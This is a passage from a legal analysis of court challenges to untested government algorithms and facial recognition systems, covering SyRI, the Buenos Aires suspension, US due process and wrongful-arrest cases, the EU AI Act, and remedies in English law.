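A Dutch court raised a different objection, based on the right to privacy. The case concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which linked government databases to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data. Civil society organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, argued that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

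The State gave the judges an outline of how the system selected people. A risk model assigned points to a set of indicators, generally giving more points to rarer ones. People whose total fell below a cut-off were not potential hits. An analysis unit checked the remaining cases for mistakes before sending the authorities "risk reports" that could lead to an investigation. The cut-off resembles a face-match threshold, since lowering it would catch more fraud but also put more innocent people under suspicion.

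The State refused to disclose SyRI's indicators or model, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, and that the labour inspectorate had validated the model. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check either claim. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

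This secrecy mattered because of the risk of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts. The judges thought that, because the system used so much data and risk profiles, it might inadvertently make connections based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. They found that nobody could tell from the legislation whether the safeguards were good enough, though they did not find that the system had actually made such connections. As in Bridges, the judges did not think a human check for mistakes was enough, in this case because how the final selection worked was also secret.

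The court held that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The court explained in its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, that the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges also criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of any independent review before a project began.

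Verification was central to the judgment, but the court did not require anyone to test SyRI. The claimants had argued that the system had not worked, since its projects had produced little. The judges replied that, under European human rights law, the State could show a pressing social need for a tool without first establishing that it was effective. They accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some interference with privacy, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable way of tackling it. The lack of any need to establish effectiveness is a weak point in the reasoning, because whether the balance is fair depends partly on how much fraud the system finds. A system that finds almost none can justify very little intrusion.

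The court was more demanding about impact assessments. The State had written one when it drew up the legislation and argued that individual projects did not need their own. That assessment predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so the judges could not tell whether it met the current standard. They also saw no good explanation for why the State had not assessed each project separately, especially as they knew of only five projects.

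The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people they represented. It refused to order the State to disclose the risk models, saying that another legal procedure was available for that and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not create a duty to disclose them. It also refused to order the destruction of all the data. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal. The claimants therefore won without learning what the risk models contained, and no test ever established whether the system had discriminated.

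A government might not have to publish the model to bring back a similar system. The court objected to the lack of insight "or at least" to the lack of legal safeguards to compensate for it. An independent body could examine the indicators in confidence and measure how often the system wrongly flagged people in different groups. That would address the State's concern about evasion better than publication would, and produce better evidence about bias. Someone reading a list of indicators might notice an obvious problem, such as points for having been born abroad. They would need to see the results to tell how an apparently neutral indicator, such as registering several vehicles in a short time, affected different groups.

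### The Buenos Aires order

Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition in 2019 to look for fugitives. The system compared faces on the city's cameras with photographs of people on CONARC, a national register of arrest warrants. The police detained Guillermo Ibarrola for almost a week because he had the same name as a wanted man. CELS, a human rights organisation, told the court that by the city's own figures the system had led to 1,648 people being handed over to the courts and to 141 "false positives" (about one for every twelve people handed over), in which the police stopped someone who had no warrant against them.

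The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA) sued in 2020, and CELS later joined as a claimant. In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* (2022). La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports that the city won a ruling in July that removed Gallardo from the case. But in September Judge Elena Liberatori held that the city had introduced the system without properly protecting residents' rights, and ruled that it could return only if oversight bodies were working.

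The city appealed, and so did the claimants, who wanted the court to strike down the legislation. In its decision of 28 April 2023, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA*, the appeal court left the legislation in force but kept the system switched off. The judges considered it premature to decide whether the legislation was unconstitutional because the city had never operated the system with the controls that the legislation required. In a 2023 statement, CELS announced that the judges had confirmed "the unconstitutionality of the use" of the system, which is accurate because it refers to the system's use and not to the legislation.

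CELS won more on one point than it had at first instance. It had argued that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. The judges said that CELS had not properly supported this claim, but some technical information about the software had never come out in the case, so nobody knew whether the claim was true of this system. The judges considered the answer essential to deciding whether the system was constitutional, so they barred the city from switching it back on until the oversight bodies had carried out the investigations and tests needed to determine whether it affected people differently depending on their personal characteristics.

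Buenos Aires must therefore examine the system for bias before switching it back on. The judges' reasoning is similar to the Court of Appeal's in Bridges, though they based it on the constitutional principle of equality and the State's duty under human rights treaties to take positive action. In both cases the claimants lacked evidence of bias, and the judges treated supplying the missing evidence as the public authorities' responsibility. The remedies differ, because South Wales Police received a declaration about past conduct, while Buenos Aires has to produce the evidence before it can use its cameras in this way again.

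The order doesn't specify a test method or an acceptable result, so it is unclear whether the city could go ahead if the tests found that the software misidentified women twice as often as men. The judges said that if the oversight bodies found a violation of constitutional rights, the claimants could bring a new challenge based on those facts. The order also requires the city to use neighbourhood security forums to explain the system to residents who ask about it, and to respond to their comments before switching it on.

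The two sides then failed to agree on how to do the audit. In February 2024 a court kept the system suspended and told them to work out an institutional framework, a budget and a method, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. One proposal was a "black box" audit, in which testers feed images into the software and record the results without seeing the code. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, said this was normal for commercial products but inadequate for a critical system run by the state. The city's security ministry suggested switching the system on and auditing it while it ran, which the court order did not allow.

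Testers could answer the appeal judges' question about bias with a black-box test, since they can measure error rates for different groups without the source code. But much of what went wrong in Buenos Aires had little to do with how well the software compared faces. The city blamed its false positives on errors in the warrant register and in the paperwork that courts sent to the register. If the register lists a warrant under the wrong man, software that recognises him correctly will still send the police after him. The appeal judges seem to have understood this, since they said the controls should cover the whole system, including the register.

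The lawsuit had also exposed misuse that no accuracy test would have found. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the city retrieved biometric data from the national population registry about ten million times, although the list of wanted people never exceeded about 40,000. Investigators who analysed the computers found that someone had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the warrant register into the search system. They had to examine logs and databases to uncover this. The campaigners were therefore right that a black-box test was not enough for the whole system, though it would have been enough for one part of the court's order.

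The system was still suspended in August 2026, when Amnesty International published its report, more than three years after the appeal ruling. The order has kept the system off the streets, as the claimants wanted, but has so far failed to produce a test. Such a condition gives opponents of a system a reason to hold out for a demanding audit, since the cameras stay off while the argument lasts. The city can also spend its money elsewhere, and Amnesty International found that it has continued to invest heavily in cameras and drones. The ruling did not bind other parts of Argentina either. In *Reconocimiento facial*, Brodersen (2025) reports that systems were operating in Tigre and the province of Salta, and that Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes were going ahead with new ones.

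### Due process in the United States

American claimants have a constitutional argument that does not depend on privacy or equality. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Property can include a job that the employer may end only for good reason, or a benefit to which someone is legally entitled. A person who stands to lose one of these must have a fair chance to contest the decision, which is difficult when it is based on a number that nobody will explain.

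*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores given to teachers. The school district bought a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress in tests, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them. The scores depended on one another, so correcting a mistake in one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

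The federal court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. The district had a legitimate aim in wanting better teachers, and the Constitution allows governments to pursue such aims by crude means. But the judge allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, but if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the district would have to stop using the scores for employment decisions. The district settled before trial and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

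The teachers asserted a right to check how their scores were calculated. Disclosing the formula and the data might let a teacher confirm that SAS had done the sums correctly, but it would not show whether the model was any good at identifying bad teachers. A correctly calculated score could still be low for reasons outside the classroom. Finding out how well the scores reflected teaching would require comparing them with other evidence, such as what happened when teachers moved to different schools.

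*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action in Idaho, dealt more directly with the accuracy of the tool itself. The state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some of their budgets fell sharply, and they could not find out why because the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. Once the claimants' lawyers obtained it, they could examine how the state had built it. Officials had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps, and derived the formula from the rest.

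In 2016 the federal court held that Idaho's budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in breach of due process. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new one. Disclosure was essential to this result because it let the claimants' experts test the tool and find its faults, whereas in Houston the court had objected that nobody could check the scores. If the replacement could be examined in the same way, the state would need evidence that its budgets matched the actual cost of people's care.

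Due process is of limited use for making police test their cameras, because it protects people whom the government deprives of something specific, such as a salary or a care budget. Someone who merely walks past a camera loses neither. A person arrested because of a false match has a much stronger claim, but by then a test would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

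The EU has written a duty to assess into legislation, so courts there will not have to derive one from general principles. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using them. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. High-risk systems include many of those used to identify faces, decide who receives benefits and assist the police. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt from this duty.

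The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do them. It must also cover human oversight and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and the Act allows a data protection impact assessment to meet some of these requirements.

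Article 27 does not require a public body to measure anything. The body must take account of the manufacturer's information when it assesses the risks, and other parts of the Act require the manufacturer to test the system and state its accuracy. Leaving the testing to manufacturers is sensible up to a point, since a small town council cannot do it itself. But the British tests of facial recognition found that accuracy can change with the watchlist, the threshold and the crowd, which the manufacturer will not know in advance. A police force that copied the manufacturer's figures into its assessment could comply with the wording of Article 27 and still know little about how the system would perform in its own area.

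The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 27. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds that Article 27 covers. A claimant therefore needs to check whether the delay has become law before relying on the article. Police use of live facial recognition is covered separately by Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans such use in public places except for a few purposes, and even then the police must first complete the assessment described in Article 27.

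National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, enforce the Act. For facial recognition used in law enforcement, the authority will usually be the data protection regulator. A public body must normally notify the authority of its assessment results. Anyone who believes that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the authority, but the Act does not expressly give them a right to sue over a missing assessment. Breaches of Article 27 are not on the Act's list of those that carry its standard fines, so the penalty depends on national law, and each country decides to what extent, if at all, its public bodies can be fined.

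Article 77 provides the Act's clearest route from documentation to testing. It allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, to demand the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system. If these are not enough to establish whether someone's rights have been infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body in Bridges's position could therefore have obtained the documents, found no error rates in them and asked for a test to measure those rates, without first persuading a judge that "due regard" required it.

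## Who can sue, when, and what they can win

Britain's equality regulator can also demand documents from a public body and take it to court, but it seldom does so over the equality duty. A challenge to untested software therefore usually depends on a private person or a charity, who must find out about the software, sue in time and be able to afford the costs if they lose.

### Standing and time limits in England and Wales

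Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, anyone seeking judicial review must have a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Judges usually apply this test generously. Someone whose face the police have scanned clearly meets it, and a campaign group with a record of work on the subject may too.

In a case decided in 2022, the Good Law Project, a campaign group, and the Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank, challenged how ministers had filled senior posts during the pandemic. The High Court held that the Good Law Project could not give itself standing on almost any subject by writing very broad aims into its constitution. But it let the Runnymede Trust argue that the Health Secretary had breached the equality duty, and granted a declaration that he had. A group suing over biased software would be wise to have an established interest in equality or policing, or to sue alongside someone affected.

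The Human Rights Act is stricter, since only a "victim" of a breach can rely on it. This normally excludes campaign groups, and Bridges could have had difficulty qualifying as a victim if the police had not accepted his word that the cameras had scanned him. Another police force might dispute a similar claim, and the system would already have deleted the claimant's evidence.

A claimant must file promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim first arose. A judge can extend this limit for a good reason, but the two sides cannot extend it by agreement. Bridges filed in October 2018, more than six months after the second deployment he complained about. A claim about those two days alone would have been late, but he also challenged the force's continuing use of the system. In *Badmus*, a 2020 case about the pay of immigration detainees, the Court of Appeal held that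 the time limit for challenging a policy could start when the policy first affected the claimant.

A claim about a single decision, such as signing a software contract, is more likely to miss the three-month deadline, because people outside the force may not hear of the contract in time. A judge may accept ignorance as a reason for delay, but a claimant can't count on it.

### The cost of suing

The loser in judicial review normally pays the winner's legal costs as well as their own. These costs can be large in a case about new technology, because regulators and government departments take part as well as the two main parties. Eleven barristers acted for the six parties to the Bridges appeal, and the hearing lasted three days.

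A judge can cap a claimant's liability for costs in a public interest case, but only after giving the claim permission to proceed. Claimants therefore have to start without knowing whether they will have this protection. A judge who grants a cap must also limit the costs the claimant can recover from the other side after winning.

The Court of Appeal's order in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) records that the parties had agreed to bear their own costs. Bridges therefore recovered nothing from the police despite winning on three grounds. Such an agreement can benefit a claimant if both sides make it early, because it removes the risk of having to pay the police's legal costs. But the claimant still needs the backing of an organisation such as Liberty, and the public body must want the court's guidance enough to agree.

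### Why a breach of the equality duty brings no damages

Under section 156 of the Equality Act, a failure to perform the equality duty gives nobody a claim in private law. So a person cannot sue a police force for compensation in an ordinary civil court for breaching the duty by never testing its software. Claimants usually enforce the duty through judicial review, which has a short time limit.

Someone harmed by the software may have other claims. A person arrested after a false match can sue for false imprisonment, and the police then have to justify the arrest. A claimant who can prove discrimination also has a right to damages. The Data Protection Act allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but the claimant has to show that the breach caused the harm. It would be hard to show that a better impact assessment would have prevented a particular stop. All these claims are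 about what happened to the person, so a court could rule against a force without considering whether the force should have tested the software.

### The equality regulator's powers

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Britain, has powers that a private claimant lacks. Under section 31 of the Equality Act 2006, it can assess whether a public body has complied with the equality duty and require the body to hand over information. If it finds a breach, it can serve a compliance notice under section 32. The body then has 28 days to explain in writing what it has done or will do to comply. If the body fails to comply with the notice, the Commission can ask the High Court to order compliance.

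The Commission can also bring its own judicial review, intervene in someone else's or pay for a claimant's lawyers. In its own case it may rely on the Human Rights Act without being a victim, as long as a victim exists. In principle, it could ask a police force for its software's error rates, learn that the force had none and go to court without waiting for someone like Bridges to sue.

The Commission has rarely used its strongest powers to enforce the equality duty. One formal assessment concerned the Treasury's 2010 Spending Review. Another, published in November 2020, found that the Home Office had not complied with the duty when it developed its "hostile environment" immigration policies, which had harmed black people of the Windrush generation who were lawfully in Britain. The Home Office then agreed to an action plan, which was a substantial result but came years after ministers had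 introduced the policies. The Commission's annual budget had also fallen from about £70 million in 2007 to about £17 million.

On artificial intelligence, the Commission has mostly published guidance, monitored how local councils apply the duty and supported other people's cases. For instance, it obtained permission to intervene in Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's challenge to the Metropolitan Police. The watchdog that the government proposed in November 2026 could make more difference than giving the Commission more powers, if the watchdog has the staff to investigate police forces and is willing to seek injunctions.

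### How people find out about a system

Bridges could sue partly because South Wales Police used its cameras openly. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, the force announced deployments on Facebook and Twitter, put large notices on its vehicles and at a radius of about 100 metres, and handed cards to people nearby. The judges still thought it reasonable to suppose that many people did not know the system was scanning them.

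The public has much less chance of noticing software used in an office. A letter asking a benefit claimant for more documents need not mention a risk score. People generally learn about these systems from an official register, a freedom of information request, an inspector's report or a journalist. Public bodies can refuse to release information that would help people evade the law or that is commercially sensitive, so a claimant may know that a tool exists without knowing whether anyone has tested it. Once a claim is under way, the public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain its decision fully to the court. The Bridges litigation produced Edgell's figures and the manufacturer's statement in this way, but it is difficult for claimants to get far enough to benefit from the duty.

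In the United States, police have sometimes hidden their use of facial recognition even from the judges who approve their warrants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio describes a Cleveland murder case in which officers sought a warrant to search a man's home without disclosing that they had relied on a facial recognition match. The trial judge excluded the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed. In Maryland, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, police concealed a false match when they applied for a warrant to arrest Kimberlee Williams, who then spent six months in jail.

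Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains how a police report can leave out the software. An officer may write that a review of the footage "and subsequent investigation" identified a suspect. The defence then sees only the evidence police collected afterwards and has no reason to ask about error rates. Known cases must therefore understate the number of people affected, by an unknown amount.

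### Injury and standing in US federal courts

Even someone who knows about an untested system may be unable to challenge it in a US federal court. The Constitution limits these courts to real disputes, so a claimant must have suffered a concrete, personal injury or face one imminently. The injury must result from the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

The Supreme Court applied these rules to a crude matching program in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and marked those with similar names as potential matches without checking dates of birth. The class action covered 8,185 people TransUnion had wrongly flagged. The Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue, but the other 6,332 could not claim damages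 for the false alert because TransUnion had kept it in its own files.

If an untested system scans a pedestrian's face and immediately deletes the scan, the pedestrian is in a weaker position than those 6,332 people, because the system never flagged the pedestrian. The pedestrian may be able to argue that the scan itself invades their privacy, but a failure to measure error rates would not by itself count as an injury. In England, Bridges did not have to show that the software had ever made a mistake about him.

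Someone whom the police have already harmed may still be unable to seek an order changing police practice. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop sued for damages and for an order restricting the use of chokeholds. The Supreme Court allowed him to pursue damages but refused to let him seek the order, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. To seek a similar order, a person jailed after a false match would have to show that the software was likely to misidentify them again.

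The United States also has no equivalent of section 149. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, but under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. A police department that buys software without testing it may be careless, but it usually doesn't intend the software to be biased.

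### What a court can order

If a claimant in England and Wales wins, the judge has several remedies to choose from and may refuse them all:

| Remedy | What it does | How a judge could use it against an untested system |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States that conduct was unlawful | Confirm that the public body should have made enquiries, and leave it to decide how |
| Quashing order | Cancels a decision | Cancel the decision to introduce the system |
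| Mandatory order | Requires the body to act | Require an assessment or a test |
| Prohibiting order or injunction | Forbids the body to act | Keep the system off until the body has tested it |
| Damages | Compensates the claimant | Compensate for a separate wrong, such as false imprisonment |

Since 2022, judges have also been able to delay the effect of a quashing order. This could suit a case about testing, because a judge could give a department six months to evaluate a fraud model and let the decision to use it lapse if the department failed to do so. The delay would spare people who depend on the service a sudden interruption, but the untested model would keep affecting people in the meantime.

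An order that makes further use conditional on a test, as in Buenos Aires, puts the most pressure on a public body. But a judge who orders a test has to describe it clearly enough for everyone to know when the body has complied, which might mean choosing a sample, a threshold and an acceptable margin of error. A judge who issues a declaration avoids these choices and relies on public bodies to respect the law once a court has explained it.

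### Why Bridges won only a declaration

By the end of Bridges, both sides agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required, so the appeal judges did not have to choose between a declaration and an injunction. The two sides disagreed about the declaration's wording, and the judges chose the police's version because it reflected the judgment more accurately.

A declaration suited the parties because both had gone to court for guidance, and the other remedies could have done little about two deployments that were already over.

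However, the agreed remedy did not specify what the force had to do before it could use the cameras again. The declaration's third paragraph records that the force had not complied with the equality duty before or during its use of the system on the two dates "and on an ongoing basis". Bias, testing and error rates appear only in the judges' reasons. If the force had resumed without making any enquiries, someone would have had to bring a new claim and ask for a stronger remedy.

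The Court of Appeal's declaration also came late, nearly 32 months after the deployment in Queen Street and 22 months after Bridges filed his claim. The force was still using the system at public events well after he filed. A claimant who wants to stop a system in the meantime can ask for an interim injunction, but the judge will weigh the harm of continuing against the harm of stopping. The police can point to the suspects they expect to catch, while the claimant may have no error rates to show how much the system's mistakes harm other people.

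### When the result would have been the same

Even when a claimant proves a breach, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest.

A claim about the equality duty has failed under this rule. In *Gathercole* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that Suffolk County Council had not properly considered how aircraft noise outside a proposed school would affect disabled children and others with protected characteristics. But the court refused to quash the permission because it concluded that the council would very probably have approved the school anyway.

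This is a serious risk for a claim about testing, because a public body that discovers bias may lawfully decide to carry on. A police force could argue that it would have used the cameras whatever a test showed. It could add that a passer-by like Bridges, whom the software did not flag, would have had the same brief scan, followed by deletion, either way.

Claimants have a good answer to the argument that testing would have made no difference, at least where nobody has yet run a test. To predict what the force would have done with the results, a judge needs some idea of what they would have been. If women turned out to be ten times as likely as men to set off a false alert, the force might have raised the threshold, changed its instructions to officers or bought another product. A judge who assumes that nothing would have changed is guessing at the information that the force failed to obtain.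 The answer weakens if the force commissions a test before the hearing and the software does well, because the force could then argue with some conviction that an earlier test would have changed nothing. The claimant would have obtained the evaluation but might still get no remedy from the court.

### The visa-streaming algorithm

A public body can also concede before a judge rules. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, worked with the legal campaign group Foxglove to challenge a program that the Home Office had used since 2015 to sort visa applications. The program graded each application green, amber or red, based partly on nationality, and officials scrutinised red applications more closely. The Home Office would not publish its list of the nationalities it regarded as higher risk.

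The claimants argued that this was racial discrimination and that the program could reinforce its own results. If officials examine applicants from one country more harshly, they will refuse more of them. Those refusals then appear to confirm that people from that country are a higher risk, and so to justify more red grades. To check whether the risk is really higher, a tester would need to know how applications fared when officials examined them equally closely.

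In August 2020, before the case reached a full hearing, the Home Office told the claimants that it would stop using the program on the 7th. It promised to redesign the process and to consider the complaints about nationality and unconscious bias, but did not accept that the program was unlawful. The Court of Appeal gave its judgment in Bridges four days after the program stopped.

The visa claimants did better than Bridges in one respect, because the system they objected to went out of use. The threat of a judgment was enough to get it withdrawn, but the claimants obtained no ruling that others could cite on whether the Home Office should have tested it. The withdrawal also produced no public measurement of how the system had treated different nationalities, and it left the Home Office with much less reason to find out what the system had done.

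### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams won more detailed promises from Detroit. Police arrested him in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a man stealing watches from a shop. He sued the city, the police chief and the detective. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes an earlier police chief's estimate that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time.

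That estimate came from the department's experience and is not a false positive rate. A search of stored photographs can return a list of similar faces even when the offender is not in the database, so the top face may be the wrong person in most searches even though the software is good at comparing faces. Interpreting the chief's figure would require separating the searches in which the offender's photograph was in the database from those in which it was not.

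In June 2024, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change how its police use the technology. Under the settlement:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result.
- They may not go straight from a result to a photo line-up and arrest the person the witness picks. They first need independent evidence linking that person to the crime.
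- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit the cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The federal court kept the power to enforce these terms for four years. Under *Lyons*, Williams would have had to show that the police were likely to arrest him wrongly again, so a judge might well have refused to impose the terms at his request. The city could agree to them without a ruling on that question.

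The audit is the part of the settlement closest to an evaluation. It can identify other people whom the police arrested on poor evidence, but it covers only searches that led to a warrant. Like Edgell's 290 alerts, these cases cannot provide error rates. The city would need a controlled test for that, and the settlement's terms on arrests do not depend on one.

### Suing after an arrest

The main American route to damages is section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment, for example, requires "probable cause" for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A claimant must usually also overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established in law.

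In November 2026 a federal court in Kentucky applied these rules to facial recognition. Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss the claim and denied the detective, Ryan Kilmer, qualified immunity at that stage of the case.

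Meredith also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened. The ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, but it gives claimants elsewhere a clear statement of the principle.

A facial recognition match supported by weak evidence may not count as "uncorroborated". In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after facial recognition software matched her to petrol station footage and a carjacking victim picked her photograph from a line-up. A federal judge dismissed her claim in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer said that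 the city had earlier offered to settle and that she planned to appeal.

In *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the ACLU argued that the match had tainted the investigation and that the line-up could not cure it. Software selects someone because their face resembles the offender's. If that person is then placed among strangers who fit only a general description, the witness may well choose them for the same resemblance, even if they are innocent. The witness would seem to confirm the match independently, but may be repeating the software's mistake. The Detroit settlement addresses this problem, but the *Osorio* principle, read narrowly, does not.

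Robert Dillon's case, filed in Florida in June 2026, also involves what police left out of a warrant application. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer investigating a crime against a child at a McDonald's treated Dillon's place on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida adds that a search of number-plate records had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. He wants damages and an injunction requiring new policies, but *Lyons* may prevent him from getting the injunction.

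Other claimants have taken different routes. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a case that depends on how the police trained their officers. A city is not automatically liable for an officer's mistake, but it may be if it was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a claim by a woman who spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota allegedly treated a facial recognition match as probable cause. Kimberlee Williams has instead filed three administrative complaints in Maryland, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

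### Does the threat of damages make anyone test?

In principle, a police department that expects to pay for wrongful arrests has a reason to learn how often its software causes them, and it could then choose a better product or a safer threshold. American cities usually pay the damages awarded against their officers, so the cost falls on the buyer of the software. Detroit is the best evidence that legal claims can change police conduct, because the city tightened its rules after two wrongful arrests and accepted further limits to settle with Williams.

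The sums are small for the country as a whole, though. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* counts 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested this way in the United States. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports a $200,000 settlement in Louisiana, less than Williams received. If all 15 had received $300,000, the total would be $4.5 million over more than six years, or less than $750,000 a year across all the departments that use the technology. Legal fees would add to this, and someone who spent months in jail might win far more. But a police chief could reasonably conclude that a claim was unlikely.

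Clear rules also don't always control what officers do. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already treated matches only as leads. In Jacksonville, Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. But *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes how Waters's officers botched an investigation that led to the arrest of an innocent man. The man lost $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers routinely arrested the most likely match without investigating first. Most of this happened before *Osorio*, so it can't show how police will respond to that ruling.

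Even a much larger threat of liability might not lead to testing, because the easiest way to avoid liability is to corroborate each match. A detective who arrests someone on a match alone is exposed even if the software has an excellent record, but checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime protects the detective whether or not anyone has tested the software. Corroboration would have helped Osorio and Dillon more than an error rate would have, but it does nothing for people whom officers briefly stop after live cameras wrongly flag them, since few of them will sue for damages.

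Testing can increase a department's legal risk. If the department measures a high error rate for black women and changes nothing, a claimant can use the result to argue that it knew about the danger and was indifferent to it. A department that never tests has no such result to hand over. The equality duty in Bridges removes the advantage of not testing, because failing to enquire is itself the breach.

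Damages suits are more likely to lead to testing through warrant applications. If officers must tell judges fully how they identified a suspect, a judge may ask how reliable the software is with photographs as poor as the one they used, and an officer can't answer without test results. But under *Osorio* the judge can simply refuse a warrant that rests on a match alone, and once there is other strong evidence, the reliability of the match may no longer matter.

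## How closely judges examine an evaluation

A duty to test achieves little if any test will satisfy it, so claimants need judges who can recognise a poor test. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal did not have to assess the quality of a test. At paragraph 199, the judges declined to choose between the evidence of Jain and Roberts and asked only whether South Wales Police had tried to satisfy themselves about bias, which they had not. If the force had run a small test on unsuitable photographs, the judges would have had to decide whether that was good enough, and they left little guidance on how to do so.

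English judges are wary of examining scientific evaluations closely. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016), a salmon fisherman on the Severn estuary challenged catch limits that the agency had based on a scientific estimate of his effect on fish from the River Wye. The High Court found it irrational to rely on the estimate. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, saying that judges should give a specialist body extra latitude on scientific and predictive matters.

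Judges sometimes intervene. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the government had used a statistical analysis to justify a cut in legal aid fees. The High Court quashed the cut, partly because the analysis was too flawed for any reasonable minister to rely on. The judges said that a serious methodological error can make a decision irrational. A claimant may use an expert to point out the error, but will fail if experts could reasonably disagree about it.

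Some evaluations of facial recognition would be vulnerable to this argument. Edgell's failure to allow for the make-up of the crowd in South Wales was a mistake of logic that a judge can follow. A claimant who argued that a test should have used 2,000 faces instead of 1,000 would be much less likely to succeed.

### The "in accordance with the law" test

No court has yet applied this reasoning to a police test of facial recognition. The main British case since Bridges, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, concerned the written rules for using the cameras, as did Bridges's first successful ground. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law". Holgate and Farbey (2026) explained that the police therefore need a legal basis, and that for facial recognition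 they have one in their common law duty to prevent and detect crime. The public must also be able to find and understand the rules. People must be able to foresee, to a reasonable degree, how the rules could affect them, so an official's power cannot depend simply on what that official wants to do.

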